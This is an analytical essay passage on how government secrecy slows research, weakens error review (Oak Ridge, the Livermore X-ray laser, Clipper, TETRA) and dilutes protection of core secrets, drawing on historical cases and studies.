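- **Microwave electronics and computing.** The American lead in both grew greatly after a decision in 1946 to release the results of wartime research.
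- **Nuclear reactors.** Research on peaceful uses accelerated in the United States and abroad after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s.
- **Transistors.** The task force found it "highly questionable" that the technology would have developed so well over twenty years if the research had not been essentially open.

These cases are suggestive, but none has a comparison group. In 1946 engineers were also returning to civilian work, and the government was about to spend heavily on electronics for the Cold War. Reactor research expanded after the government declassified the field, but a 1954 law had also allowed private companies to own reactors for the first time. Companies might have hurried to build them even if more of the science had stayed secret. The transistor case is weaker still, because it compares what happened with what the task force imagined would have happened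 under secrecy. The task force also chose all three cases to support its argument and did not look for secret fields that had advanced quickly.

The task force reported that secret laboratories were finding it harder to attract the most brilliant people, and one member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre if this went on for another decade. But in 1970 many American scientists were also avoiding the Pentagon because they opposed the Vietnam War. The report alludes to the atmosphere of the time but does not separate its effect from that of secrecy.

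Later writers have relied on this report so often that the evidence can look stronger than it is. The Moynihan Commission drew on it for its claims about science, and Quist cites it for the claim about microwaves and computers. Both repeat one group's judgement, which should count only once. The group was well informed, and its members' careers gave them little reason to exaggerate the harm done by secrecy. But their judgement doesn't show how much secrecy slows research, or rule out that other changes explain most of the three cases.

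### Secret patents in the Second World War

A better test would compare similar inventions that stayed secret for different lengths of time, for reasons unrelated to their quality. The Second World War came close to providing one. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office withhold patents and order applicants to keep their inventions secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 of these orders, covering roughly one application in 25, for inventions ranging from radar and codes to synthetic rubber. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these orders to measure how secrecy affected later invention.

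Secrecy orders were easier to impose than to lift. Four agencies reviewed patent applications, and a request from any one of them was enough for an order. All four had to agree to lift an individual order, and the applicant had no right of appeal. The patent office then cancelled nearly all outstanding orders at once, effective November 30, 1945. An invention from 1940 could therefore have been secret for five years, and one from mid-1945 for only a few months. The main exceptions were patents from the atomic bomb project, which stayed secret and which Gross excluded.

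Gross measured later invention by citations, the references in a patent to earlier, closely related inventions. Patent examiners supplied most of these at the time, so a citation shows that someone later invented something similar, but not that they had read the earlier patent. He couldn't simply compare the citations of secret and open patents, because reviewers had picked the more important inventions for secrecy. On average, the secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as a typical patent of the same kind and year.

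His solution was to use a closer comparison group and then look at how the gap changed. He had records of about 19,000 applications that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open, of which 13,131 became patents. For each filing year he compared the secret patents with these open ones in the same technical class. In simplified form, the effect of shorter secrecy is

(*S*₁₉₄₅ − *O*₁₉₄₅) − (*S*₁₉₄₀ − *O*₁₉₄₀)

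where *S* is the share of secret patents that at least one later patent cited, and *O* is the same share for the open patents. If reviewers chose more important inventions, this raises *S* in both years and cancels out, provided that they applied the same standard throughout the war. Gross found no sign in their records that the standard had changed.

The table gives his results for inventors who had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that ran much of America's wartime research. The delays in the second column are for all secret patents, compared with other patents of the same class and year.

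| Year of filing | Extra years before the patent was granted | Gap in the chance of ever being cited, secret minus open (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 | −6.5 |
| 1941 | 2.3 | −3.9 |
| 1942 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| 1943 | 0.8 | +2.1 |
| 1944 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 | +6.4 |

Secret patents from 1945 were more likely to be cited than open ones, as one would expect if reviewers had chosen important inventions to keep secret. Secret patents from 1940, which could stay secret much longer, were less likely to be cited than open ones. The difference between the 1940 and 1945 gaps was about 13 percentage points. The gap did not change steadily from year to year, and only the 1943 and 1945 gaps differ from the 1940 gap by more than chance would easily explain. But two other checks support Gross's interpretation. Secrecy made no difference to how often inventors cited their own earlier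 patents, as expected, since an order did not hide an invention from its owner. The loss of citations also appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, which suggests that secrecy reduced follow-on invention only temporarily.

Gross found no such effect for inventors who did have contracts with the wartime research office, and the effect disappeared from the average when he combined the two groups. One plausible reason is that contractors could get permission to share a secret invention with reliable people who needed it, especially military suppliers. If this is right, the government can avoid much of the damage from secrecy by sharing an invention with the people most likely to build on it, which is easier when it already knows who they are.

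Gross also compared firms that had received at least one secrecy order by the share of their wartime applications in a given field that was placed under secrecy. After accounting for prewar records, a firm with all of its applications in a field under secrecy was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a firm with almost none. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Small firms and firms without government contracts reacted most strongly. Some firms may have kept inventing and protected the results as trade secrets, but Gross doubted that this was the main explanation, because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones.

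Commercial delay is harder to measure, and he had data from only one company. He searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues, compared with about a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents. By the 1949 edition there was no clear difference.

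The secrecy orders also seem to have worked. Gross traced new technical words from the titles of secret patents through other patents and the millions of books that Google has scanned. Use of these words did not jump until 1945, when the orders were lifted, which is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of public view. It is weak evidence that foreign governments had not learned of them, because spies do not publish the designs they copy.

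Gross's study is much better evidence than the Seitz report's three cases, but it does not isolate the effect of withholding information. A secrecy order also delayed the inventor's patent and usually prevented sales, so a firm could lose interest in a field simply because it expected no profit there. The study also does not measure overclassification. The reviewers apparently chose carefully which inventions to keep secret, and the harm Gross found came from hiding inventions that many people would agree were worth hiding in wartime. Hiding inventions that pose no danger does similar harm without improving security.

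Gross did not show that secrecy slowed American invention as a whole. The technical fields with the highest rates of secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the total effect may have been limited. The Patent Office has used secrecy orders far more sparingly since the war. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued them on 1,171 of 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000.

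### Fusion before and after 1958

Controlled fusion is an example of a whole field that governments declassified at once. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In the early 1950s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were each trying in secret to use it to generate electricity. They kept the work secret partly because a working fusion reactor would produce large numbers of neutrons, which could be used to make plutonium for bombs.

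The secrecy broke down in stages. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear program, described some of his country's fusion research in a lecture at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory. Britain and the United States jointly published some of their results in January 1958. By September, when the United Nations held a conference on atomic energy in Geneva, both had declassified their work on confining fusion fuel with magnetic fields. Scientists could now discuss their machine designs, their measurements and the theory of plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion takes place.

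American, British and Soviet fusion researchers found that they had been repeating one another's work. All three countries had built machines that squeezed plasma with the magnetic field of a current running through it. Richard Post in California and Gersh Budker in Moscow had separately invented the magnetic mirror, which traps plasma between two regions of strong field. Because of secrecy, each country had paid to develop the same ideas, which the others discovered anyway.

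Plasma physics then grew into an ordinary academic subject, and the countries began to learn from each other's experiments. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported unusually good results from the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine. Many foreign physicists doubted the results. The following year a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow, measured the plasma's temperature and confirmed the claim. Laboratories in the United States and elsewhere soon switched to tokamaks. This probably could not have happened under the rules of 1955.

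Even so, the tokamak results came ten years after the Geneva conference, and no fusion power station has yet supplied electricity to the public. Plasma proved much harder to control than anyone had expected. The case is strong evidence that secrecy caused duplication and that openness helped a good design spread, but it is little help in estimating how much sooner the field would have advanced if governments had opened it in 1951.

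### Szilard's charge and Groves's defence

The most serious accusation against wartime secrecy is that it delayed the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked with Enrico Fermi on the first nuclear chain reaction, made this accusation in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), a memorandum for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, the head of the wartime research office. He complained that from the autumn of 1940 the authorities had forbidden groups working on related parts of the uranium problem to exchange views freely.

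Szilard's best example comes from Columbia University, where he and Fermi were studying fission while Harold Urey worked on separating uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, from ordinary uranium. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements but had too little contact with Urey to combine them with his work. As a result, they did not realise that separated uranium could make a bomb small enough to be practical. A handful of British physicists, who were free to discuss both subjects, did realise it, and the British government told the Americans in mid-1941.

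Szilard also believed that compartmentalization was still doing harm in 1944. The project was separating uranium by two methods that he considered clumsy, and he thought physicists would probably have found a faster and cheaper one already if more of them had known the basic facts. He admitted that he could not name the missing inventions. He argued that no one could predict who would make a discovery, so the safe course was to inform a large group and encourage them to think about the problem.

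The memorandum gives other examples of lost time, including four months on an unsuitable engineering contractor and five months on an experimental reactor that managers moved from Chicago to Tennessee. But Szilard blamed these delays mainly on managers who made decisions without listening to the scientists. That complaint is about authority as much as secrecy, so these months should not be counted as time lost to compartmentalization.

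General Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project only in September 1942, so he was not responsible for the missed connection at Columbia, but he did extend and enforce the system. His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own jobs and nothing else. He defended it partly for security and partly because he thought it made people concentrate on their work, an attitude the Nuclear Museum sums up as "Stick to your knitting!" He was also running a much larger enterprise than the physicists could see from their laboratories. Goldberg (1995) observes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves understood the scientists' contributions were crucial, but only one of many components the project could not do without.

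In testimony that Quist quotes, Groves told a Senate committee in 1946 that a scientist does a better job the more he knows about his own and related fields. In atomic research, however, he said "the military security overrides that". He and Szilard therefore agreed that compartments made scientists less effective, but disagreed about how much this mattered and whether the protection was worth it.

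Szilard was plainly too pessimistic about the wartime methods. The two separation methods he disparaged produced the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and the plutonium reactors, to which he gave little better than an even chance, also worked. But their success doesn't settle the argument, because he could still have been right that there were better methods to find.

Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb in less than three years, is weak evidence for Groves's policy of compartmentalization because the laboratory was an exception to it. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted on weekly meetings at which the senior scientists could discuss one another's problems, even though the laboratory had the project's hardest scientific task. Unlike most secret programs, the Manhattan Project also employed most of the leading nuclear physicists and chemists in the United States and allied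 countries, as Quist notes, so secrecy shut out relatively few of the people who could have helped. The Defense Science Board made the same point about wartime research generally, and warned that special access was much more damaging in peacetime, when most good scientists worked elsewhere.

The case of Klaus Fuchs is also a good argument for Groves's compartments, though Groves could not have known about it at the time. Fuchs, the most damaging of the Soviet spies, worked at Los Alamos, where information moved most freely. Tighter compartments there might have limited what he learned, but they would also have made it harder for everyone else to solve the problems of building the bomb.

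Szilard was probably right about 1940 and 1941. He described a specific connection that the Americans missed and that British scientists, who discussed their work more freely, found. The British may also have been quicker for other reasons. The delay he can demonstrate is less than a year, from the restrictions of autumn 1940 to the British message. His claim about better separation methods remains a reasonable guess.

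The Pentagon has recently faced a similar problem with its space programs, many of which it had put into special access compartments. In January 2024 John Plumb, then its senior official for space policy, announced that the department had replaced classification rules that were about twenty years old. Officials wanted to share more with allies, companies and other parts of the armed forces. Their decision suggests that the people running these programs had come to see the compartments as an obstacle, but the Pentagon did not publish an estimate of how much time or work was lost because of them.

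## How secrecy weakens review and lets errors stand

Secrecy hides a result from people who might build on it or notice that it is wrong. Quist thinks that uncorrected errors may be among the most harmful effects of classifying science. Any specialist can examine a paper in an open journal, but a classified report goes to a few cleared readers, and perhaps none of them knows the subject well enough to check it. The Seitz task force wrote that classification stifles criticism. Quist adds that without good critics, a group may follow a dead end for longer and gradually lower its standards.

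### Why the number of reviewers matters

Suppose that a report contains an error, and that *k* people review it independently, each with a chance *q* of spotting the error. One reviewer misses it with probability 1 − *q*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

A large group of reviewers can catch an error that each of them would probably miss. If each reviewer independently has a 5 percent chance of finding it, at least one of ten will find it about 40 percent of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 99 percent of the time.

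The formula assumes that one reviewer's failure makes the next reviewer no more likely to fail. This is doubtful when the reviewers share an employer and a clearance, whether they are reading a weapons report or a developer's list of subjects to exclude from an AI model. They have often learned the same methods and read the same restricted reports, and their jobs may depend on the program they are reviewing. Quist cites a 1972 law review article that warned that the only experts on a secret weapon may be people with a stake in it, so Congress has to take their word. Sharing a nationality may be enough to cause the problem. The mathematician John von Neumann told a Senate committee in 1946 that within one country there is always "a certain inbreeding of ideas".

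Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that all the reviewers share an assumption that hides the error from them, and that otherwise each has a 10 percent chance of spotting it. A single reviewer still finds the error 5 percent of the time, as before, but adding reviewers now helps much less.

| Number of reviewers | Chance of finding the error if reviewers are independent | Chance if they may share a blind spot |
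|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The figure in the last column never rises above 50 percent, no matter how many reviewers an agency adds. To raise it further, the agency needs someone who does not share the assumption.

One benefit of secrecy is that an enemy's mistakes also last longer when nobody outside corrects them. During the Second World War, German physicists measured a property of carbon inaccurately and gave up on using it in a nuclear reactor. American physicists had the right value but did not publish it. Quist believes that German research would probably have gone much better if they had. He may be giving one measurement too much weight, but publishing the American figure would certainly have let the Germans check their own.

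### Uranium at Oak Ridge

Most workers at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that separated uranium for the atomic bomb, could not have found the plant's most dangerous error because they did not know that uranium could be dangerous in that way. Having more of them check the work would not have helped, since none of them had any chance of seeing the error.

In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalled many years later how secrecy had hidden a danger at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. The Army wanted to keep all information about the bomb's design at Los Alamos, where he had worked as a young physicist. Senior staff at Oak Ridge knew that they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the people under them did not know what they were making. Army officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required, and they assumed the plant was safe because it would never hold that much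 at once. They did not realise that under some conditions a far smaller amount could start a nuclear reaction and kill people nearby.

The physicist Emilio Segrè discovered the problem while investigating why Oak Ridge kept making mistakes when it measured the purity of its uranium, despite instructions from Los Alamos. He insisted on visiting the plant, though the Army objected at first. There he saw workers moving a container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said yes. When he asked whether it might explode, they were alarmed, and the Army took their alarm as proof that it should never have let the information into the plant.

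Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Segrè to inspect the whole Oak Ridge plant while two groups of physicists calculated what would be safe. Feynman then went there to explain the results and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but had missed others on the far side of the same wall.

The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that the staff could not follow the rules reliably without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge then set up groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers began redesigning the plant.

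Feynman was a famous storyteller, and it is his own estimate that the plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention. But the story is good evidence that knowing the reason for a rule can help workers spot dangers the rule doesn't mention. A worker who knows only that certain boxes must stay apart may see no harm in putting more boxes behind the wall. Other wartime plants ran the same risk. In an interview listed in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security & Secrecy*, W.K. MacCready recalled that operators at his separations plant could not be told what any of their chemicals were.

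Even a reviewer who understands very little can be useful. When Feynman returned to check the new design, he could not read the blueprints and was too embarrassed to say so. He pointed to a symbol he thought might be a valve and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes through the drawings and told him he had found a real flaw.

### The Livermore X-ray laser

In the 1980s scientists at Livermore, the California weapons laboratory, hoped to use a nuclear explosion to power a laser that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The project was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defence. The laboratory tested its devices underground, where instruments had to measure an intense, extremely brief pulse beside a nuclear explosion. The beam's brightness and much about how the scientists measured it were secret.

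Some of the measurements were wrong. *SDI Program* (1986), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that Livermore's own scientists had questioned the accuracy of some results. The laboratory changed some equipment, and in July 1985 it gave officials revised data to replace figures it had presented in June. Later accounts credit the first warning to George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist who saw that part of the measuring device could give off its own light when the bomb heated it. Physicists at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, then checked and found the effect he had described.

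By then the uncorrected figures had reached William Casey, the director of the CIA. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) reports that Lowell Wood, a Livermore physicist, briefed Casey in April 1985 and relied on results that the laboratory later found to be incorrect. The report examined a longer dispute over how Wood and Edward Teller, Livermore's most famous scientist, had promoted the laser.

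Their main critic was Roy Woodruff, who directed the laboratory's weapons work. In December 1983 Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he told the chief arms negotiator, Paul Nitze, that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. The design was still mainly theoretical, and nobody had tested it in a nuclear explosion. Woodruff drafted letters to correct both claims, and described the second as "Not impossible, but very unlikely." The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send them, so he did not. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985.

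GAO's findings only partly support Woodruff. Batzel had not stopped him from speaking, and Woodruff met the science adviser in person and spent about two hours with Nitze. But he never got to present his case to Casey or to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller. Woodruff's own official statements had also been quite optimistic. Three weeks after Teller's first letter, Woodruff wrote in a memorandum that two of the three quantities Teller had mentioned were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Livermore scientists who knew the program disagreed about which of the disputed statements were accurate, and GAO did not try to decide who was right. But Woodruff's successor, George Miller, agreed that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and said it still was not, and the United States never built the weapon.

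The reviewers did find the measurement error, so the formula for detection leaves out part of the problem. Let *r* be the chance that a person who finds an error can reach and persuade somebody with the power to correct it. The chance of a correction is then

*r* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ]

If reviewers find 40 percent of errors but only half of their findings reach the right person, the organisation corrects only 20 percent. In open science, a critic can raise the share of findings that get through by publishing. Woodruff could not publish classified results, so he depended on private meetings and on his director, Batzel, who disliked putting the disagreement in writing. George Dacey, one of two investigators the Energy Department later appointed, thought Batzel had been entitled to ask that it be kept out of writing, but conceded that the record would have been more complete with more of Woodruff's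 views in it.

The energy secretary, John Herrington, also wanted to keep the dispute private, saying it should be "fought out inside the lab", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. A reader's letter to the newspaper, *A Gag on Science*, quoted him as opposing public disagreement among scientists if it would damage the laboratory. A disagreement can damage a laboratory because one side is right, so the risk of damage is a poor reason to keep it private.

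Outsiders could not settle the matter themselves because they could not see the data behind the competing conclusions. In 1986 GAO rejected a newspaper's claim that the instruments had a "design flaw", but said it could not explain why in an unclassified report. Pete Stark, a California congressman, later demanded that GAO retract its 1988 report as inaccurate and biased, and The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reported that the agency refused.

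### Secret ciphers

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. This helps because users can change a stolen key in minutes but may need years to replace a stolen design. Many cryptographers also publish their designs so that other people will try to break them, and they trust a cipher only after many good attempts have failed.

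The Clipper chip departed from this practice. The Clinton administration announced it in 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authority listen to them. The National Security Agency designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. Each chip sent a block of data with the call so that the police could identify the key they needed, and a receiving chip would not decrypt the call without a valid block.

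In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with a prototype card that used the same system. The receiving device checked whether a block was valid using a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. Someone who kept trying random blocks would find, after about forty minutes on average, one that passed the check but was useless to the police. A caller could therefore use the government's encryption without giving the government access. The flaw threatened police access, which was the reason for building the chip, but not the caller's privacy. Blaze found it without knowing how Skipjack worked, because he could test the device. If the agency had kept the hardware away from outsiders too, the flaw might have lasted until criminals discovered it.

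The ciphers in TETRA, a European radio standard, stayed secret for more than two decades. Police forces, emergency services and operators of power grids and railways in many countries have used TETRA radios since the 1990s. Manufacturers could see the ciphers only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, recovered the ciphers from a radio and published their findings in 2023. One cipher, TEA1, shortened its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That left about 4 billion possible keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all quickly.

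TEA1's designers must have known about the shortened key. The standards body denied that the key was a back door and said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength. At Oak Ridge, secrecy had hidden the danger from the staff, but here it hid the weakness from the customers, some of whom were protecting important systems with a cipher much weaker than they thought. Intelligence services may well have found the weakness years earlier, and they would have had no reason to tell anyone.

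Publication does not guarantee that anyone will find a flaw. The Needham–Schroeder protocol, a method for two computers to confirm each other's identity, appeared in 1978. Many people had read it by the time Gavin Lowe published a serious attack on one version in 1995. In the formula, *k* is the number of people who look for errors, which can be small even when a document is public.

### Decisions made in secret

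Quist also describes how the Royal Navy chose a system in 1912 and 1913 for aiming its guns at moving ships several miles away. The navy kept both the competing systems and the selection process secret. Citing the historian William McNeill, Quist says that secrecy was a major reason the navy picked the worse system, and that it suffered heavily as a result at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, where it lost more ships than the Germans did.

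Historians still disagree about whether the navy was wrong to choose the equipment of Frederic Dreyer, one of its own officers, over that of Arthur Pollen, a businessman. Jon Sumida has argued that Pollen's was better and that the navy rejected it for bad reasons. John Brooks has defended Dreyer's equipment and blamed the poor British shooting on other causes. Pollen complained at the time, but he was trying to sell the navy his own system. The case is therefore weak evidence that secrecy let an error stand. Decades of open research have not settled the question, so outside experts in 1912 might not have settled it either. They could, however, have asked for a fair trial of both systems at sea.

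In April 1961 the United States landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, after planning the operation in secret. The planners hoped the landing would start a popular revolt against Fidel Castro, and historians agree that this was an error. No revolt followed, and Castro's forces quickly defeated the exiles.

Moynihan recounts that a social scientist, Lloyd Free, had already collected evidence that a revolt was unlikely. In the spring of 1960 Free, who was no admirer of Castro, surveyed a thousand Cubans and asked them to rate their lives at that time, five years earlier and five years in the future. They were very hopeful about the future, and most of them dreaded the return of Fulgencio Batista, the dictator Castro had overthrown. Free concluded that Cubans were unlikely to give up their "overwhelming allegiance" to Castro. His report was public. American agencies received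 it, and the Cuban embassy ordered ten copies.

The planners therefore had access to the information they needed. Moynihan suspected that they would have paid more attention to the survey if it had been secret, because officials who work with secrets tend to dismiss anything else. A simpler explanation for their neglect of the survey is that Free could hardly object to a plan he had not heard of. The CIA also kept the operation from most of its own analysts, whose job was to judge how Cubans would react, and left the plan's designers to estimate its chances of success.

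Moynihan goes too far when he says that the invasion "need not have happened" and treats the survey as sufficient reason to stop it. The survey was a year old by the time of the landing, and opinion can change quickly after a revolution. President Kennedy might have gone ahead anyway, since he was under pressure to act against Castro and would have had to deal with about 1,400 trained exiles if he cancelled. But anyone who knew about both the plan and the survey could have asked why the planners expected a revolt, and because of the secrecy, few people knew about both.

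Secrecy can prevent people who know the truth from correcting a public error. During the 1960 election, Kennedy claimed that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had produced evidence against this "missile gap", but Richard Nixon, his opponent and the serving vice president, could not reveal it. Quist thinks this may have affected the result, though the election was so close that almost anything might have. Either way, voters judged a major issue without the best evidence.

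### Review by people with clearances

Defenders of secret research can reply that good reviewers don't have to be outsiders. The government can give clearances to capable scientists or ask one laboratory to check another's work. A few experts may also do better than a crowd. If each of five specialists has a 30 percent chance of spotting an error, at least one will find it 83 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a hundred casual readers who each have a 1 percent chance.

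Several of the cases support this reply. Segrè and Feynman both worked inside the Manhattan Project, and they found dangers at Oak Ridge that its staff had missed. Feynman also described visiting the project's Chicago laboratory, where a group had worked on a problem for three months and solved it in half an hour after he suggested a different approach. But few later programs have employed so many of the leading experts.

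Reviewers with clearances also examined the X-ray laser. Tom Ramos, a physicist who worked on it, recalled presenting his ideas to several peer review boards before he could include his lasers in a test. GAO interviewed reviewers from inside and outside Livermore and contacted members of JASON, a group of scientists with clearances, many of them professors, who advise the government on technical questions. The reviewers generally supported the research but had identified problems that the program needed to address. Together with the check at Los Alamos, this shows that secret review could find a subtle error within a few years of the first tests without help from the public.

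It is harder to say whether these reviewers were independent enough. GAO wrote in 1986 that the critics named in the press "were not outside or independent critics" but participants and peer reviewers. It meant this as reassurance that they were being constructive. But people who take part in a program may hesitate to say that it should end, even when they are frank about a faulty instrument. The Energy Department later asked two men to investigate Woodruff's complaint. Dacey had been president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and John Foster had helped found Livermore and had once been its director. Both knew the subject well and had spent much of their careers in the field they were judging.

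A cleared panel also reviewed Clipper's cipher, Skipjack. In 1993 the government let five outside experts study it, and they reported no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. They seem to have been right. After the National Security Agency declassified Skipjack in 1998, cryptographers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but no practical way to break the complete cipher. However, the panel's published report dealt with the cipher, and the flaw Blaze found was in the system around it. Unlike a cleared panel, whose sponsor usually tells it what to examine, an outsider can start wherever something looks odd.

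JASON has protected its independence partly by choosing its own members. In 2002 the Pentagon's advanced research agency stopped sponsoring the group after JASON refused to admit people the agency had picked, and JASON had to find another sponsor. A less prestigious panel might have given in.

Nobody knows what share of errors cleared reviewers catch, because many of their reports are secret and an error that everybody missed leaves no record. Outsiders publish the errors they find, so the public hears more about those, and a list of famous cases will make secret review look worse than it is. An agency could get a better estimate by planting harmless errors in some of its classified reports and counting how many its reviewers caught, a method software engineers have used to test their own checking.

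## How a large volume of secrets weakens protection of the important ones

Slower research and weaker review might be acceptable if wide secrecy at least kept the most dangerous information safe. Many critics, including the Moynihan Commission, think that agencies would protect their core secrets, the ones whose loss would do the most harm, better if they kept fewer secrets overall. People who hold this view usually run together four separate claims:

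- Agencies spread their guards, investigators and money over too many things.
- People stop respecting markings that they often see misused.
- More secrets require more people with clearances, any of whom may leak.
- Barriers around secrets stop colleagues more often than they stop determined spies.

Some of these explanations could be true and others false, and they call for different remedies. An agency that is short of guards can hire more without declassifying anything, but more guards won't make its staff take a silly marking seriously.

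### The Coolidge Committee and Justice Stewart

In August 1956 the defense secretary, Charles Wilson, asked the lawyer Charles Coolidge and four retired senior officers to find out why military secrets kept reaching the press. They consulted about fifty people and reported in November. The Coolidge Committee (1956) concluded that the Pentagon both withheld and leaked too much, and that the two problems were connected. It found the classification system "so overloaded" that the protection of real secrets had suffered.

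The committee thought the mass of classified paper had given many people in the department a "casual attitude" towards it. When officials classified too much, the extra work of following security rules seemed unreasonable. The committee compared this with Prohibition, which failed because too few people accepted it. It also found that investigators could rarely tell who had leaked information because so many people had seen it. It advised the Pentagon to give Top Secret papers to fewer people.

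The committee also blamed leaks on causes other than overclassification. It believed that most deliberate leaks came from senior people trying to help their own branch of the armed forces, and that punishment had been too slow and too lenient. It doubted that clearing the backlog of old classified documents would do much to protect current secrets. This counts against the view that volume alone is the problem, but it makes sense, since papers in a locked warehouse take up little of anybody's attention. The committee could not measure the damage, because the worst losses, secrets lost to real spies, were the least likely to be discovered.

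The best-known version of the argument dates from 1971, when the government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a Top Secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled against the government in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurring opinion that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". He thought cynical or careless people would then disregard the system, and others would manipulate it to protect or promote themselves.

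Critics of secrecy have repeated the remark ever since, and the Moynihan Commission paraphrased it in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations*. Stewart offered it as a supposition, without evidence, while advising presidents on how to use a power he believed was theirs. His remark concerns respect for the system and does not support the claims about guards or the number of people with clearances.

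The Pentagon Papers leak is a poor example of how too many secrets weaken protection of the important ones. The Pentagon had made only fifteen copies of the study. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst with authorised access, photocopied one because he thought officials had misled the public about the Vietnam War. He might have done so even if every other Top Secret document in Washington had been properly classified.

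### Guards and money

The defense secretary and the Director of Central Intelligence set up the Joint Security Commission in 1993. In *Classification Management*, a chapter of its 1994 report, the commission quoted a general who compared the classification system to protecting every blade of grass on a baseball field. That would take a hundred players, when four could protect home plate. The commission found that even inside compartments, nobody had clearly identified the critical information, so people had to protect everything.

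If an agency has a fixed amount of protection and divides it evenly, halving the number of secrets doubles the protection for each one. Some officials thought the government could make that cut. In August 2004 a House subcommittee asked Carol Haave, the Pentagon official in charge of information security, how much was overclassified. "How about if I say 50-50?" she replied, according to The Washington Times (2004). Government Executive's *Agencies criticized for overclassifying information* (2004) reported that Thomas Kean, the chairman of the 9/11 Commission, had told reporters in July that half the classified documents he reviewed did not need to be classified. Blanton later quoted him as saying three-quarters. These figures are impressions, and the difference between Kean's two shows how loosely people use them.

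In practice, the amount of protection is not fixed. Steven Aftergood wrote in the Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy* that agencies had created over 14 million new secrets in a year, an increase of 25 percent. Their spending on classification had risen by $1 billion, or about 15 percent, to $7.5 billion. Spending therefore grew only somewhat more slowly than the number of new secrets, but it also had to cover the protection of old ones.

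Agencies protect documents in groups rather than one at a time. A locked building costs about the same whether it holds ninety classified files or a hundred, so removing ten saves almost nothing. An agency saves much more only if it can close the building or stop investigating people who no longer need clearances.

The Joint Security Commission found a clear case of badly distributed protection. Two military services and the Energy Department were working on the same technological application. One service made its program Top Secret with special access and required guards who could use deadly force. The other made its program Secret with special access and did little more than strictly enforce the need-to-know rule. The Energy Department treated its own as ordinary Secret information. A spy who wanted the technology could have targeted the least protected of the three programs. The managers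 knew about one another's programs but refused to agree on a common standard, which would have solved the problem without declassifying anything.

### Respect for the markings

By the 1990s many insiders did not trust the classification system to protect the information that needed it. The Joint Security Commission reported that as confidence fell during the 1980s, officials moved more information into compartments. At the time of the report, the Pentagon had over a hundred special access programs, and the intelligence agencies still had over 300 compartments, down from more than 800.

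People would hardly have built an expensive second system of compartments if they had trusted ordinary classification markings, so its existence is good evidence that those markings had become less effective. Compartments also suggest a reply to the critics, because an agency can protect a core secret in one however many trivial secrets it keeps outside. This works only while compartments stay small, and officials have the same reasons to overfill them as to overclassify.

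In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists with security clearances, studied the classification system for the Pentagon and found that frustrated military staff often bypassed it (The Washington Times, December 2004). Staff classified documents at too low a level so that they could carry them between meetings more easily. Troops treated pictures from Predator drones as unclassified and relied on improvised precautions to protect them.

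JASON blamed rigid, outdated rules and very slow clearances. Overclassification makes this worse by applying inconvenient rules to more documents, but rules that are easier to follow might improve compliance as much as having fewer secrets would. No published study seems to have measured whether people who handle many trivial secrets become more careless with the important ones. An agency could check a random sample of each office's markings for overclassification, then compare the offices' records of security violations.

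### The arithmetic of leaks

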